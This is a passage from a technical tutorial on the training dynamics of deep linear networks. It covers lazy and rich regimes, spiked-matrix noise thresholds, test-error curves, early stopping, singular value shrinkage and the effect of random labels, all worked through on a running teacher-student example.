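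The balance between the layers matters as well as their overall size. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the training equations for starts in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals a number λ times the identity matrix. For a single mode this means that b² − a² = λ, and the equation for its strength becomes

τ ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) · (ŝ − s)

With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation, and the learning curves are S-shaped. When |λ| is much larger than 2ŝ, the square root is practically constant and the student learns the fraction 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ) of every mode, whatever its strength. The running example has these rise times, with every mode still starting at 0.001:

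| Mode | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 6 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Teacher, 4 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.034 |
| Teacher, 2 | 1.64 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| Strongest noise | 2.18 | 0.31 | 0.035 |

At λ = 20 the strong-first order has almost disappeared, although the starting strength is as small as before. The starting weights are now b = 4.47 and a = 0.0002. A small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that strong modes come first; the weights have to be small in *both* layers. While the network learns the strongest mode, b grows by only 4 per cent, and nearly all the learning happens in the layer that started small. From the balanced start, a and b each grow almost eightyfold.

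The effect of large starting weights can also depend on which layer has them. The running example has 100 inputs but only 50 hidden units and 50 outputs. If W₂ starts large, W₁ can learn the whole task while W₂ stays almost fixed. If W₁ starts large, it initially passes on only 50 of the 100 input dimensions, which generally don't contain everything the task requires, so W₁ has to turn during training. Dominé and colleagues find that learning in this case is lazy at first and then enters a "delayed rich" phase.

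Braun and colleagues show that networks with large starting weights can still learn features that reflect the structure of the task, rather than lazy features, if those weights are balanced. They trained networks to place eight living things in a family tree, using three kinds of starting weights. Small random weights gave a slow, stepwise fall in the error and features that matched the tree. Large random weights gave a fast, exponential fall and features that did not match the tree. Large balanced weights gave both the fast, exponential fall and features that matched the tree.

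In that task, all three networks ended with the same input-output map. The same is true in the running example, where the data determine the final map completely. The starting weights there affect only the route to that map and what the student has learned if training stops early. When many maps fit the training data, the starting weights also affect the final map. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to complete a 30 by 30 matrix with a single mode from 20 per cent of its entries. With small starting weights, the test error approached zero. In the lazy regime, the solutions had almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as that of predicting zero everywhere, or higher.

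### Telling the regimes apart

To tell whether a network is lazy or rich, a practitioner can begin with the loss curve. With white inputs, a lazy network's training error falls from the first step and looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A rich network's error stays flat at first and then drops, possibly several times.

The singular values of W, the product of the weight matrices, give a more direct test. In the rich regime they rise from near zero one after another, along S-shaped curves, while in the lazy regime they approach their final values together. If the data's modes are known, it is better to plot uᵢᵀWvᵢ for each mode i, which measures how much of that mode W contains.

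Another check is to change the scale of the starting weights. In the running example, making every starting weight ten times smaller adds about 0.38 to the length of the first plateau with two matrices, and makes the plateau about 100 times as long with four. A network that is still lazy after the change trains more slowly along a curve of the same shape. Simon and colleagues describe a similar control for networks in general, which is to multiply the output by a constant. A smaller constant pushes the network towards the rich regime and a larger one towards the lazy regime.

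Lazy training, large balanced weights, and small weights on data with many modes of similar strength can all produce a smooth loss curve, so the curve alone does not prove that training is lazy. Training can also start lazy and become rich later. In diagonal networks with large starting weights of size α, *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds a lazy phase on a time scale of 1/α² and a rich phase after it. One can determine whether training was lazy by comparing the hidden features before and after training, for instance through the matrix W₁ᵀW₁, which measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to different inputs.

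## Work out how much of the true signal survives in noisy data

Learning strong modes first helps with new data only if the strong modes come from the teacher. The student learns the modes of C, which is the teacher matrix W̄ plus a noise matrix Z. The noise changes the strength and direction of each teacher mode and adds many modes of its own. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) calculated these changes for large matrices in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. Lampinen and Ganguli apply their results to the student's training data.

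A spiked matrix is a noise matrix with a few strong modes added to it. Spiked matrices are still a standard tool in this field. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) use them to describe the hidden weights of deep linear networks trained on random data.

### The modes of pure noise

Suppose first that there is no teacher, so C is Z. Lampinen and Ganguli draw the entries of Z independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance one divided by the number of inputs. In the running example, Z has 50 rows and 100 columns, so the variance is 0.01. Each row therefore has a squared length of about 100 × 0.01 = 1.

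If the rows were exactly at right angles to one another, every singular value of Z would be 1. Random rows are only roughly at right angles, and the small overlaps among 50 of them spread the singular values over a band, the noise bulk. In large matrices it runs from

1 − √A to 1 + √A

and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the density of singular values within it:

P(ŝ) = √(4A − (ŝ² − 1 − A)²) / (πAŝ)

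The aspect ratio A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and it sets the width of the band of noise singular values. The band narrows towards 1 when there are very few outputs relative to inputs, runs from 0.29 to 1.71 when A = 0.5, and stretches from 0 to 2 when there are as many outputs as inputs. Making the matrices larger at the same A adds noise modes but does not make the strongest one any stronger.

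The teacher can stand out from noise of nearly the same total size because its strength is concentrated in three modes. These contribute 36, 16 and 4 to the total squared strength, whereas no single noise mode contributes more than 1.71², or 2.9. If the teacher's total were spread evenly over 50 modes, each would have a strength of 1.06, well inside the range of the noise.

### The detection threshold

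Now add one teacher mode of strength s̄. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the result changes abruptly at

s̄ = A^(1/4)

Above this threshold, one singular value of C separates from the bulk, and its directions partly match the teacher's. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, 1 + √A, and its match with the teacher's directions tends to zero as the matrices grow. This is a case of the BBP (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché) transition. In the running example the threshold is 0.84, and Lampinen and Ganguli describe a task of exactly that strength as impossible to learn on its own.

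A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let ū and v̄ be the teacher's output and input directions, and suppose we start with a guess at v̄ that has a small cosine β with it.

1. Multiplying the guess by C gives s̄β along ū, plus noise of length √A. The cosine with ū is therefore about s̄β/√A.
2. Rescaling the result to length 1 and multiplying it by Cᵀ gives s̄²β/√A along v̄, plus noise of length 1.

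One round trip multiplies the cosine β by s̄²/√A, so the guess improves only if s̄² is greater than √A. For a poor guess, each round multiplies the cosine by 5.7 if the teacher mode has strength 2, and by 0.35 if it has strength 0.5. The calculation wrongly treats the noise in the two steps as independent, but it still gives the exact threshold.

A teacher mode below the threshold is still part of C. Anyone who already knew ū and v̄ could estimate s̄ by calculating ūᵀCv̄, with a standard error of only 0.1 in the running example. Without ū and v̄, the mode is lost because its strength is spread over many data modes, none of which aligns with it.

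Other methods can't do much better unless they know more about the signal or the noise. In *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime*, Chevreuil and Loubaton (2018) consider square matrices, for which the threshold is 1. They prove that below this threshold, no test can reliably distinguish a teacher with noise from noise alone, although some tests do better than chance. Their proof assumes the teacher's directions are random.

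*Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (2018) cites non-rigorous arguments that, when the signal's directions have certain kinds of known structure, one can estimate the signal below the threshold, although this takes a lot of computation. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) shows that, for symmetric matrices with non-Gaussian noise, transforming each entry before looking for strong modes improves detection. A deep linear student uses neither method, because gradient descent works directly on C and uses no information about the structure of the teacher's directions.

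### Inflated strengths and tilted directions

Above the threshold, a teacher mode of strength s̄ appears in the data with strength

ŝ = s̄ · √(1 + 1/s̄²) · √(1 + A/s̄²)

The data strength is always greater than the true strength because noise adds length. Multiplying ū by Cᵀ gives s̄v̄ plus a noise vector with a squared length of about 1. In many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, so by Pythagoras the total squared length is about s̄² + 1. Similarly, multiplying v̄ by C gives a vector with a squared length of about s̄² + A. The two square roots in the formula are the factors by which noise lengthens s̄v̄ and s̄ū, and both approach 1 as the teacher mode gets stronger.

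Shmalo (2026), in *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws*, gives the same result in squared form, ŝ² = s̄² + 1 + A + A/s̄². The last term is negligible for a strong mode, so in the running example noise adds about 1.5 to the squared strength. That is a small change for a mode of strength 6, whose square is 36, but a large one for a mode of strength 2, whose square is 4.

The added noise also tilts the directions. The vector Cᵀū has a squared cosine of about 1/(1 + 1/s̄²) with v̄, even though calculating it requires the true ū. The data's own modes do slightly worse. Their squared cosines with the teacher's directions are

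input direction: (1 − A/s̄⁴) / (1 + 1/s̄²)

output direction: (1 − A/s̄⁴) / (1 + A/s̄²)

The denominators account for the tilt that remains even when the other direction is known. The numerator, which reaches zero at the threshold, accounts for the further loss from having to estimate both directions from the same noisy matrix. Input directions tilt more than output directions because noise can alter all 100 of their coordinates, compared with 50 for output directions.

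The overlap of a mode is the product of its two cosines:

O(s̄) = (1 − A/s̄⁴) / √((1 + 1/s̄²)(1 + A/s̄²))

The table gives the values for A = 0.5. It includes a teacher mode of strength 1, which is not in the running example, to show what happens near the threshold.

| Teacher strength s̄ | Data strength ŝ | Tilt of input direction | Tilt of output direction | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.12 | 10° | 7° | 0.98 |
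| 4 | 4.19 | 14° | 10° | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 28° | 22° | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 60° | 55° | 0.29 |
| 0.84 or less | 1.71 (edge of the bulk) | 90° | 90° | 0 |

The mode of strength 1 is weaker than the strongest noise mode, but noise inflates its measured strength to just above the noise bulk. Its measured directions are still mostly noise.

Noise makes the data mode stronger without adding signal. The weakest teacher mode in the running example has a data strength of 2.37 and an overlap of 0.82, so the data mode contains 2.37 × 0.82 = 1.94 of the teacher mode, slightly less than the true 2. The rest, with a strength of 1.37, points in directions unrelated to that teacher mode. A student that learns the data mode completely also learns this part.

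Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the singular values. Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, show that for square matrices the correction with the lowest mean squared error replaces ŝ with √(ŝ² − 4), in the units used here, and sets any singular value inside the bulk to zero. A teacher mode of strength 3 appears in such data at 3.33, and this correction reduces it to 2.67. The corrected value is below the true strength because a mode that points partly in the wrong direction adds less error when it is smaller.

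In the running example, the three strongest data modes can account for 92 per cent of the teacher's total squared strength if each is set to its best possible strength. The weakest teacher mode loses a third of its squared strength, and the strongest loses 4 per cent.

### Why going from strong to weak finds signal first

Every teacher mode that can be partly recovered from the data has a data strength above the noise bulk. Above the threshold, ŝ increases with s̄, so the teacher modes keep their order. A model that learns the data's modes from strongest to weakest therefore learns all the recoverable signal before any of the noise, starting with the most accurate directions.

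This is a property of the data, whether or not anyone trains a network on them. One could get much of the same benefit by computing the singular value decomposition of C and discarding every mode inside the bulk. A student with two weight matrices and small starting weights benefits because it learns the strongest modes first, while a student with one matrix does not.

### When the formulas hold

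Lampinen and Ganguli checked the formulas on simulated data with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. For square matrices, the formulas simplify to ŝ = s̄ + 1/s̄ for the data strength and 1 − 1/s̄² for the overlap, with a threshold of 1. They compared the simulated singular values with the predicted bulk and plotted data strength and overlap against teacher strength. As predicted, a data mode left the bulk and its directions started to match the teacher's once the teacher mode was strong enough.

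The theorems describe the limit of infinitely large matrices. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that in finite matrices, a singular value separated from the bulk varies around its predicted position by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the matrix size. With 100 inputs, this is roughly 0.1. The gap of 0.66 between the weakest teacher mode and the bulk is much larger than that, but a teacher mode of strength 1 would be only 0.02 above the edge and could not be reliably told from noise. In small data sets, modes therefore become detectable gradually as their strength passes the threshold.

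The teacher must also have few modes compared with the size of the matrix. Shmalo proves that the formulas still hold when the number of modes grows, as long as it grows more slowly than the matrix. When the number of modes is a fixed fraction of the matrix size, the signal changes the shape of the bulk. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, study teachers whose modes all have the same strength and find that the critical squared strength rises with the cube root of that fraction. For three equal modes and 50 outputs, the leading term of their formula raises the threshold from 0.84 to about 1.14. The running example's teacher modes are all well above this threshold, but even a few extra modes matter for weak signals.

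Independent Gaussian noise is a more restrictive assumption. Shmalo extends the formulas to some non-Gaussian noise with independent entries, but correlated noise can change the result completely. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (Chen, Skerk and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated noise with no preferred directions, where the limits depend on how the noise's singular values are distributed.

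Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give an example where the noise is a random square orthogonal matrix, so all its singular values are 1. In this case, there is no threshold below which a teacher mode becomes undetectable. A mode of strength 0.5 appears in the noisy data with a singular value of 1.28, whereas Gaussian noise of the same total size would hide it. Shmalo notes that there is generally no single formula linking s̄ to ŝ when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. With such noise, errors shared by many outputs could form a strong mode of their own, which a student would learn early.

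Whether the inputs are white also matters here. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, train a single weight matrix on inputs with unequal variances and follow the modes of its symmetrised weights. For some signal strengths, a teacher mode separates from the noise partway through training and later merges back into it, as the directions with little input variance slowly fill with noise. When the input variances are equal, modes that separate from the noise do not merge back.

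## Compute the test error over time and choose when to stop

At any time t, the learning curve gives the strength s of each student mode, and the overlap measures how well that mode's directions match the teacher's. Lampinen and Ganguli combine the two into a formula for the test error throughout training.

### The test error formula

Test error is the sum of squared entries of W − W̄, divided by the same sum for W̄. Expanding the square gives the sum of squared entries of W, plus the same sum for W̄, minus twice the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the student is aligned with the data, a mode that grew from a teacher mode adds s·s̄·O to the sum of products, where O is the overlap. A mode that grew from noise adds nothing in large matrices, because its directions are at right angles to the teacher's. The result is

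test error = [Σ(s² + s̄² − 2·s·s̄·O) + Σ s²] / Σ s̄²

The first sum in the brackets and the sum in the denominator run over the teacher modes, while the second sum in the brackets runs over the noise modes. For this second sum, Lampinen and Ganguli multiply the number of noise modes, 47 in the running example, by the average of s² over the Marchenko-Pastur distribution.

They write the contribution of a teacher mode as (s − s̄)² + 2·s·s̄·(1 − O). Here (s − s̄)² is the cost of having the wrong strength, and 2·s·s̄·(1 − O) is the cost of having tilted directions. A teacher mode that the student hasn't started to learn costs s̄². Once the student has learned it completely, so that s = ŝ, the formulas for ŝ and O reduce the cost to

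1 + A + 3A/s̄²

For strong modes this is close to 1 + A, however strong they are. In the running example, learning the mode of strength 6 lowers its contribution to the test error from 36 to 1.54. For the mode of strength 4 the contribution falls from 16 to 1.59, and for the mode of strength 2 from 4 to 1.88. A noise mode adds nothing to the test error at first and ŝ² at the end, which is 1 on average, so the 47 noise modes together add about 47.

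### A complete run

The table follows the running example from start to finish, with two weight matrices and a starting strength of 0.001.

| t/τ | From teacher modes | From noise modes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.000 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| 1.25 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| 1.5 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.093 |
| 1.71 | 0.081 | 0.004 | 0.085 |
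| 2 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| 2.5 | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.301 | 0.390 |
| End of training | 0.089 | 0.839 | 0.929 |

If the student learned the teacher modes one after another, the test error would drop from 1 to 0.38, then to 0.13 and then to 0.09. With two matrices, the student learns the modes over overlapping periods, so the drops merge. The test error is lowest, at 0.085, when t/τ is 1.71. By then the student has learned nearly all of the two strongest teacher modes, 58 per cent of the weakest and 17 per cent of the strongest noise mode. After that, the test error rises while the training error keeps falling to zero.

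The last row also shows how accurate the formula is for matrices of this size. A fully trained student equals C, so its error is the squared size of the noise divided by the squared size of the teacher, which averages 50/56, or about 0.89. The formula gives 0.93 because it is exact only for very large matrices.

When the signal is strong, the error can level off before it rises. Suppose the teacher had only the mode of strength 6. The error would reach its minimum of 0.041 at t/τ = 0.97 and would still be only 0.045 at 1.5, because the student would have already learned the teacher's mode and barely started to fit the noise. Any stopping time between 0.9 and 1.5 would work well. The full example has no flat stretch, because the weakest teacher mode is still rising when the noise modes start to rise.

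A student with a single weight matrix does much worse on the same data. Stopping early only changes the scale of its copy of C, and its lowest error is 0.47, at t/τ = 0.75. Both students can represent the same maps and would end training with the same error, so the whole difference between 0.47 and 0.085 comes from the order in which they learn.

### What the simulations found

Lampinen and Ganguli tested the formula on networks with the same dimensions as the running example. The teachers had either one or three modes, with varying strengths. For each teacher, they trained an aligned student and a random one, and compared the measured training and test errors with the theory. The theory has no constants to fit, because the task and the starting strength determine the whole curve.

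The aligned students followed the predicted curves very closely. With one teacher mode, the test error had a single sharp drop if the signal was strong enough, and with three modes it had several. In both cases, it rose once the students began to fit the noise bulk.

The random students lagged slightly behind the aligned students, and the lag was longer for weak teachers, but even then the two groups' lowest test errors matched almost perfectly. The formula therefore predicts the error at the best stopping time more reliably than the stopping time itself. Lampinen and Ganguli found the same pattern in deeper students and in students of other widths. For linear networks with a single output, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) also concludes that optimal stopping should work about as well in deep networks as in shallow ones.

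### The best strength for a single mode

The cost of a teacher mode can be rearranged as

(s − s̄·O)² + s̄²·(1 − O²)

Only the first square depends on s, so the cost is lowest when

s = s̄·O

The best learned strength for a mode is less than the true strength s̄, because part of the mode points in the wrong direction. The data strength ŝ is larger than s̄, so the learned strength of every teacher mode passes its best value before training ends.

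For a teacher with one mode, dividing the remaining cost by s̄² gives a lowest test error of 1 − O². The tilt of the directions sets this limit, and no choice of stopping time can remove it. Putting s = s̄·O into the learning curve gives the time at which the mode reaches its best strength:

t/τ = ln[(ŝ/ε − 1) / (ŝ/(s̄·O) − 1)] / (2ŝ)

The results for the running example are as follows.

| Teacher strength s̄ | Data strength ŝ | Best strength s̄·O | Time it is reached | Lowest error, 1 − O² |
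|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.12 | 5.88 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 3.81 | 1.27 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 0.33 |

The last column leaves out the noise modes. Lampinen and Ganguli justify this by assuming that the student stops before it reaches the noise bulk. In their simulations with one teacher mode, the lowest errors agree with the formula. In the running example, the assumption is safe for strengths 6 and 4 but not for strength 2. If the teacher had only the mode of strength 2, the student would have learned 22 per cent of the strongest noise mode by the time the teacher mode reached its best strength. Counting the noise raises the lowest error from 0.33 to 0.41. With a starting strength of one millionth, the learning of the teacher and noise modes would overlap much less in time, and the lowest error would be 0.33 even with the noise counted.

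### One stopping time for several modes

With gradient descent, one stopping time sets the strengths of all the modes. At t/τ = 0.97 the strongest mode is at its best value, but the student has learned only 4 per cent of the weakest teacher mode. At 1.81 the weakest is at its best value, but the other two have overshot theirs and the noise modes are growing. Lampinen and Ganguli describe this as a trade-off between teacher modes of different strengths, since the student has overfitted the strong ones by the time it learns the weak ones.

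In the running example, the trade-off is mild. If each teacher mode had its best strength and the noise modes stayed at zero, the test error would be 0.076. Gradient descent could reach about 0.080 if the noise modes added no error, but it reaches 0.085 when their error is included. About half of the gap between 0.076 and 0.085 comes from noise that the student has begun to learn. The rest arises because the student overshoots the best strengths of the two strong modes and hasn't finished learning the weak one.

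Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, show that learning modes at different times can also make the test error fall, rise and then fall again. Like Lampinen and Ganguli, they write the error as a sum of one curve per mode. Each curve falls steadily, rises steadily, or falls and then rises, but their sum can dip twice when the student begins to overfit one mode well before it learns another. With a single matrix, this difference in timing has to come from unequal input variances, while with two matrices, unequal strengths in C are enough. In their simulation of a two-matrix network with ten modes, one much stronger than the other nine, the error dipped twice. A network with one matrix did not show this dependence on strength.

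In the running example, the student learns the modes at overlapping times, so the test error dips only once. With much smaller starting weights, the error would rise slightly as the student finished learning each mode and fall again as it began learning the next. These bumps would be small because overshooting adds 0.001 to the test error for the mode of strength 6, 0.002 for strength 4 and 0.010 for strength 2.

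### Setting each strength separately

Since the best strength of each mode is known from the formulas, it is possible to skip training and build the map directly. Lampinen and Ganguli give this algorithm, which uses only the training data and the noise strength:

1. Calculate the input-output correlation matrix C and its singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the modes with a singular value above 1 + √A, the edge of the noise bulk, and set all others to zero. In the running example the edge is at 1.71, and the singular values 6.12, 4.19 and 2.37 remain.
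3. For each remaining mode, work back from the data strength to the teacher strength. Solving the earlier formula for s̄ gives s̄² = [q + √(q² − 4A)]/2, where q = ŝ² − 1 − A. The data strength 2.37 leads back to 2.
4. Calculate the overlap O from s̄ and replace ŝ with s̄·O. The strengths become 5.88, 3.81 and 1.63.
5. Put the matrix back together from the new strengths and the data's own directions.

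Gavish and Donoho combine the third and fourth steps into one formula, √(q² − 4A)/ŝ, which extends their rule for square matrices to other shapes.

Two simpler rules are common in statistics. Hard thresholding keeps every mode above a cut-off at its full data strength and deletes the rest. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. Gavish and Donoho give the best cut-off and the best amount to subtract, which are 1.98 and 1.71 when A = 0.5. The table compares all these methods on the running example.

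| Method | Strengths given to the teacher modes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value shrinkage | 5.88, 3.81, 1.63 | 0.076 |
| Two matrices, best stopping time | 6.12, 4.18, 1.38 | 0.085 |
| Hard thresholding | 6.12, 4.19, 2.37 | 0.089 |
| Soft thresholding | 4.42, 2.48, 0.66 | 0.163 |
| One matrix, best stopping time | 3.24, 2.21, 1.25 | 0.47 |

Gradient descent does slightly better than hard thresholding because it stops partway through learning the weakest mode, whose directions are the least accurate. Soft thresholding does badly because it shrinks the strong modes, which need almost no correction, by the same amount as the weak one. *OptShrink* (Nadakuditi, 2013) shows that thresholding rules derived from convex penalties on the singular values, which include soft thresholding, always do worse than the best rule.

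The algorithm needs the noise strength, which is usually unknown. Gavish and Donoho estimate it by dividing the median singular value of C by the median for pure noise of strength 1, which is about 0.91 when A = 0.5. A few strong teacher modes hardly change the median, so we can estimate the noise strength without knowing which modes come from the teacher. Nadakuditi calculates the best mode strengths directly from the data for a wider class of noise.

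Although the theory describes very large matrices, Gavish and Donoho found it useful for small ones too. They searched numerically for the best strengths in noisy 20 by 20 matrices with one teacher mode, and the results agreed with the formula. In other simulations, the predicted errors were good approximations when the number of teacher modes was at most about a tenth of the matrix size. The running example is within that limit, with three modes and 50 outputs.

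Lampinen and Ganguli prove that shrinkage is never worse than gradient descent in this setting. Shrinkage relies on white inputs and a linear teacher, so it is more a benchmark than a replacement for gradient descent. But it shows that early stopping misses some of the achievable accuracy, even at the best stopping time.

### Choosing the time without knowing the teacher

Calculating the test error requires knowing the teacher, so in practice the best stopping time has to be estimated from data. The usual method is to hold back some examples, measure the error on them during training and keep the student with the lowest error. The held-back outputs are noisy too, but their noise is independent of the student, so on average it adds the same constant to the error throughout training and doesn't change when the error is lowest.

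Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery*, prove that this works for a close relative of the deep linear network. Their teacher is a symmetric matrix with few modes, and the data are noisy weighted sums of its entries. The student is a product UUᵀ, where U can have many more columns than necessary, and it trains by gradient descent from small random weights. At some point in training, its squared error is at most of order

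σ²·n·r/m

where σ² is the noise variance, n the size of the matrix, r the number of teacher modes and m the number of measurements. The number of columns in U does not appear, so at the right moment an oversized student has the same guarantee as one of the right size. Ding and colleagues then prove that held-back measurements identify a student with an error of the same order. The number of measurements needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of students compared.

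A stopping time chosen for one run does not apply to another with different starting weights. In the running example, reducing the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 moves the best stopping time from 1.71 to about 3.26, which nearly doubles the training. It also lowers the best error from 0.085 to 0.080, because the longer training separates the weakest teacher mode from the noise more cleanly.

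Stopping too early loses weak signal. At t/τ = 1.2, half a unit before the best time, the test error is 0.112, and almost all of the excess over the minimum comes from the mode of strength 2. Stopping half a unit too late gives about 0.13, because the student has picked up noise. Between 1.5 and 1.9, the error is less than 10% above its minimum. Stopping one unit too early gives about 0.48, because the student has learned only half of the strongest mode, while stopping one unit too late gives less than 0.3. Training to the end brings the error back up to 0.93.

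Stopping when the validation error first rises can also fail. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) warns that the error may later fall again, in which case stopping early may give a worse result than training longer. One remedy, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), is to adjust the step sizes of different coefficients or layers, which can remove the double descent. A simpler precaution is to train well past the first minimum and choose the best student afterwards.

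No stopping time makes it useful to learn signal close to the noise bulk. In the running example, a teacher mode is detectable if its strength is above 0.84, but learning it completely lowers the test error only if its strength is above about 1.48. Below that, the noise in its directions adds more error than the signal removes. A mode of strength 1 contributes an error of 1 if the student ignores it and 3 if the student learns it completely. The error is lowest, at 0.92, when the student learns the mode to a strength of 0.29. Gradient descent can't make use of this small gain because the mode's strength in the data, 1.73, is almost the same as that of the strongest noise modes, so the student learns them all together.

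The late rise in test error occurs in the linear model but may not occur in other networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks fitted the random labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error only after they had fitted every random label, so early stopping brought no visible benefit. A linear student with white inputs cannot keep the noise it fits from affecting its predictions on new inputs, because it applies the same matrix to every input.

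## Change the task and see how the error moves

If the best test error depends mainly on the task, then changing the teacher should change that error substantially, even when the network stays the same. We can test this in the linear model by dividing the same signal among more modes, replacing the outputs with random ones, or adding a second task.

### The same signal in more modes

In the table, the teacher's squared strengths always add up to 16, but this total is divided equally among more and more modes. Equal modes reach their best strength at the same moment, so one stopping time is best for all of them, and the lowest test error is 1 − O², where O is the overlap. The table is calculated with an aspect ratio of 0.5 and without the noise modes, assuming the matrices are much larger than the number of teacher modes.

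| Teacher modes | Strength of each | Overlap | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The four tasks have the same total signal and the same noise, and a network with enough hidden units can fit the training data for any of them perfectly. But the student recovers nearly all of the first teacher and nothing of the last.

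Each mode has to stand out from the noise on its own. Even when the student learns a mode at the best strength, a squared error of s̄²(1 − O²) remains, which is 1.45 for a mode of strength 4 and 1.33 for a mode of strength 2. This error hardly depends on the mode's strength, so four modes of strength 2 leave nearly four times the error of one mode of strength 4, though the squared strengths sum to 16 in both cases. At most 22 equal modes with that total can stay above the detection threshold of 0.84, so with 32 equal modes the student can recover none.

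Even the 0.92 for sixteen modes is optimistic, because gradient descent cannot separate modes of strength 1 from the noise. With only 50 outputs, Forner and colleagues' correction for teachers with many modes would put all sixteen below the threshold.

A bound on test error that ignores how the signal is divided among the modes must allow an error of 1 for all four tasks, which is 11 times too high for the teacher with one mode. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that any bound based on architecture alone is likely to be extremely loose.

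### Why random labels take longer to learn

To study random labels, Lampinen and Ganguli keep the inputs and replace the outputs with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variance. This spreads the variance of the outputs over every mode the data can have.

In the running example, the squared entries of C add up to about 106, of which 56 come from the teacher and 50 from noise. Randomising the outputs keeps this total but removes every preferred direction, so C becomes pure noise with an average squared strength of 106/50 = 2.12 per mode. In general, the squared noise strength of the randomised data is

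σ² = Σs̄² / (number of outputs) + 1

Lampinen and Ganguli print the last term divided by the number of inputs, which does not fit their own scaling of the noise.

Here σ is 1.46, so the noise bulk stretches by a factor of 1.46, to between 0.43 and 2.49. The strongest mode in the data falls from 6.12 to 2.49, and the first rise in training comes later, at t/τ = 1.57 instead of 0.71. In a simulation with the dimensions of the running example, Lampinen and Ganguli found this stretched band of singular values and a later drop in training error.

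The learning curves give the training error throughout the run.

| t/τ | Training error, teacher's outputs | Training error, random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The network starts learning the random outputs later than the teacher's outputs but finishes sooner, because the teacher's outputs also contain noise. Their weakest noise mode, with strength 0.29, is weaker than the weakest mode of the randomised data. The dilution of the signal therefore explains a slow start, but explains a slow finish only when the original task has little noise. If the teacher's outputs had no noise, their weakest mode would rise at time 1.9, while the last mode of the randomised data would rise at about 9.2.

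Zhang and colleagues found that when image networks were trained on random labels, the training loss took longer to begin falling but then fell quickly, so the total training time grew only by a small constant factor. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) counted the passes needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy when Gaussian noise replaced some of the training images. Noise made training longer, and the delay grew with the size of the data set. If the original labels contain few errors, as one would expect in standard image collections, the linear model also predicts that noise lengthens training, but not by how much.

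A newer experiment confirms the difference in speed but not the effect of data set size. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on parts of CIFAR10 and counted how often each image had to appear before training accuracy reached 95 per cent. The count, extrapolated to an unlimited data set, was about 10 with true labels, 35 with random labels and 29 with random pixels. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, the count fell as the data set grew, even for random labels. They do not identify the cause.

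The theory for white inputs also doesn't explain why random pixels are easier to fit than random labels on real photographs, because C would be pure noise of the same strength in both cases. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference and suggested that random images are easier to tell apart because they lie further from each other than photographs of the same class do.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives a rival explanation for the slow learning of random labels. It considers networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Such a network fits some patterns of labels across the training set faster than others, and correct labels lie mostly along the fast patterns. This order depends only on the network and the inputs. In a deep linear network with small starting weights, the order instead depends on how strongly the inputs and outputs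 are associated, so it exists even when the inputs have no structure.

If the second mechanism is at work in ordinary networks, their hidden weights should depend on the kind of labels they learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports this dependence in three types of network, including one for images and one for sequences. A few modes dominated the inner weight matrices when the networks learned true labels, but the rank was much higher with random labels. This fits the idea that random labels spread over many modes, but it does not show that the spread slows training.

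### Two tasks in one network

Learning a second task can change how much of the first the student recovers. Lampinen and Ganguli train one student on two teachers, A and B, which share 100 inputs and have 50 outputs each. They define the transfer benefit of B for A as the student's lowest test error on A when it learns A alone, minus its lowest test error on A's outputs when it learns both, so the benefit is positive when B helps.

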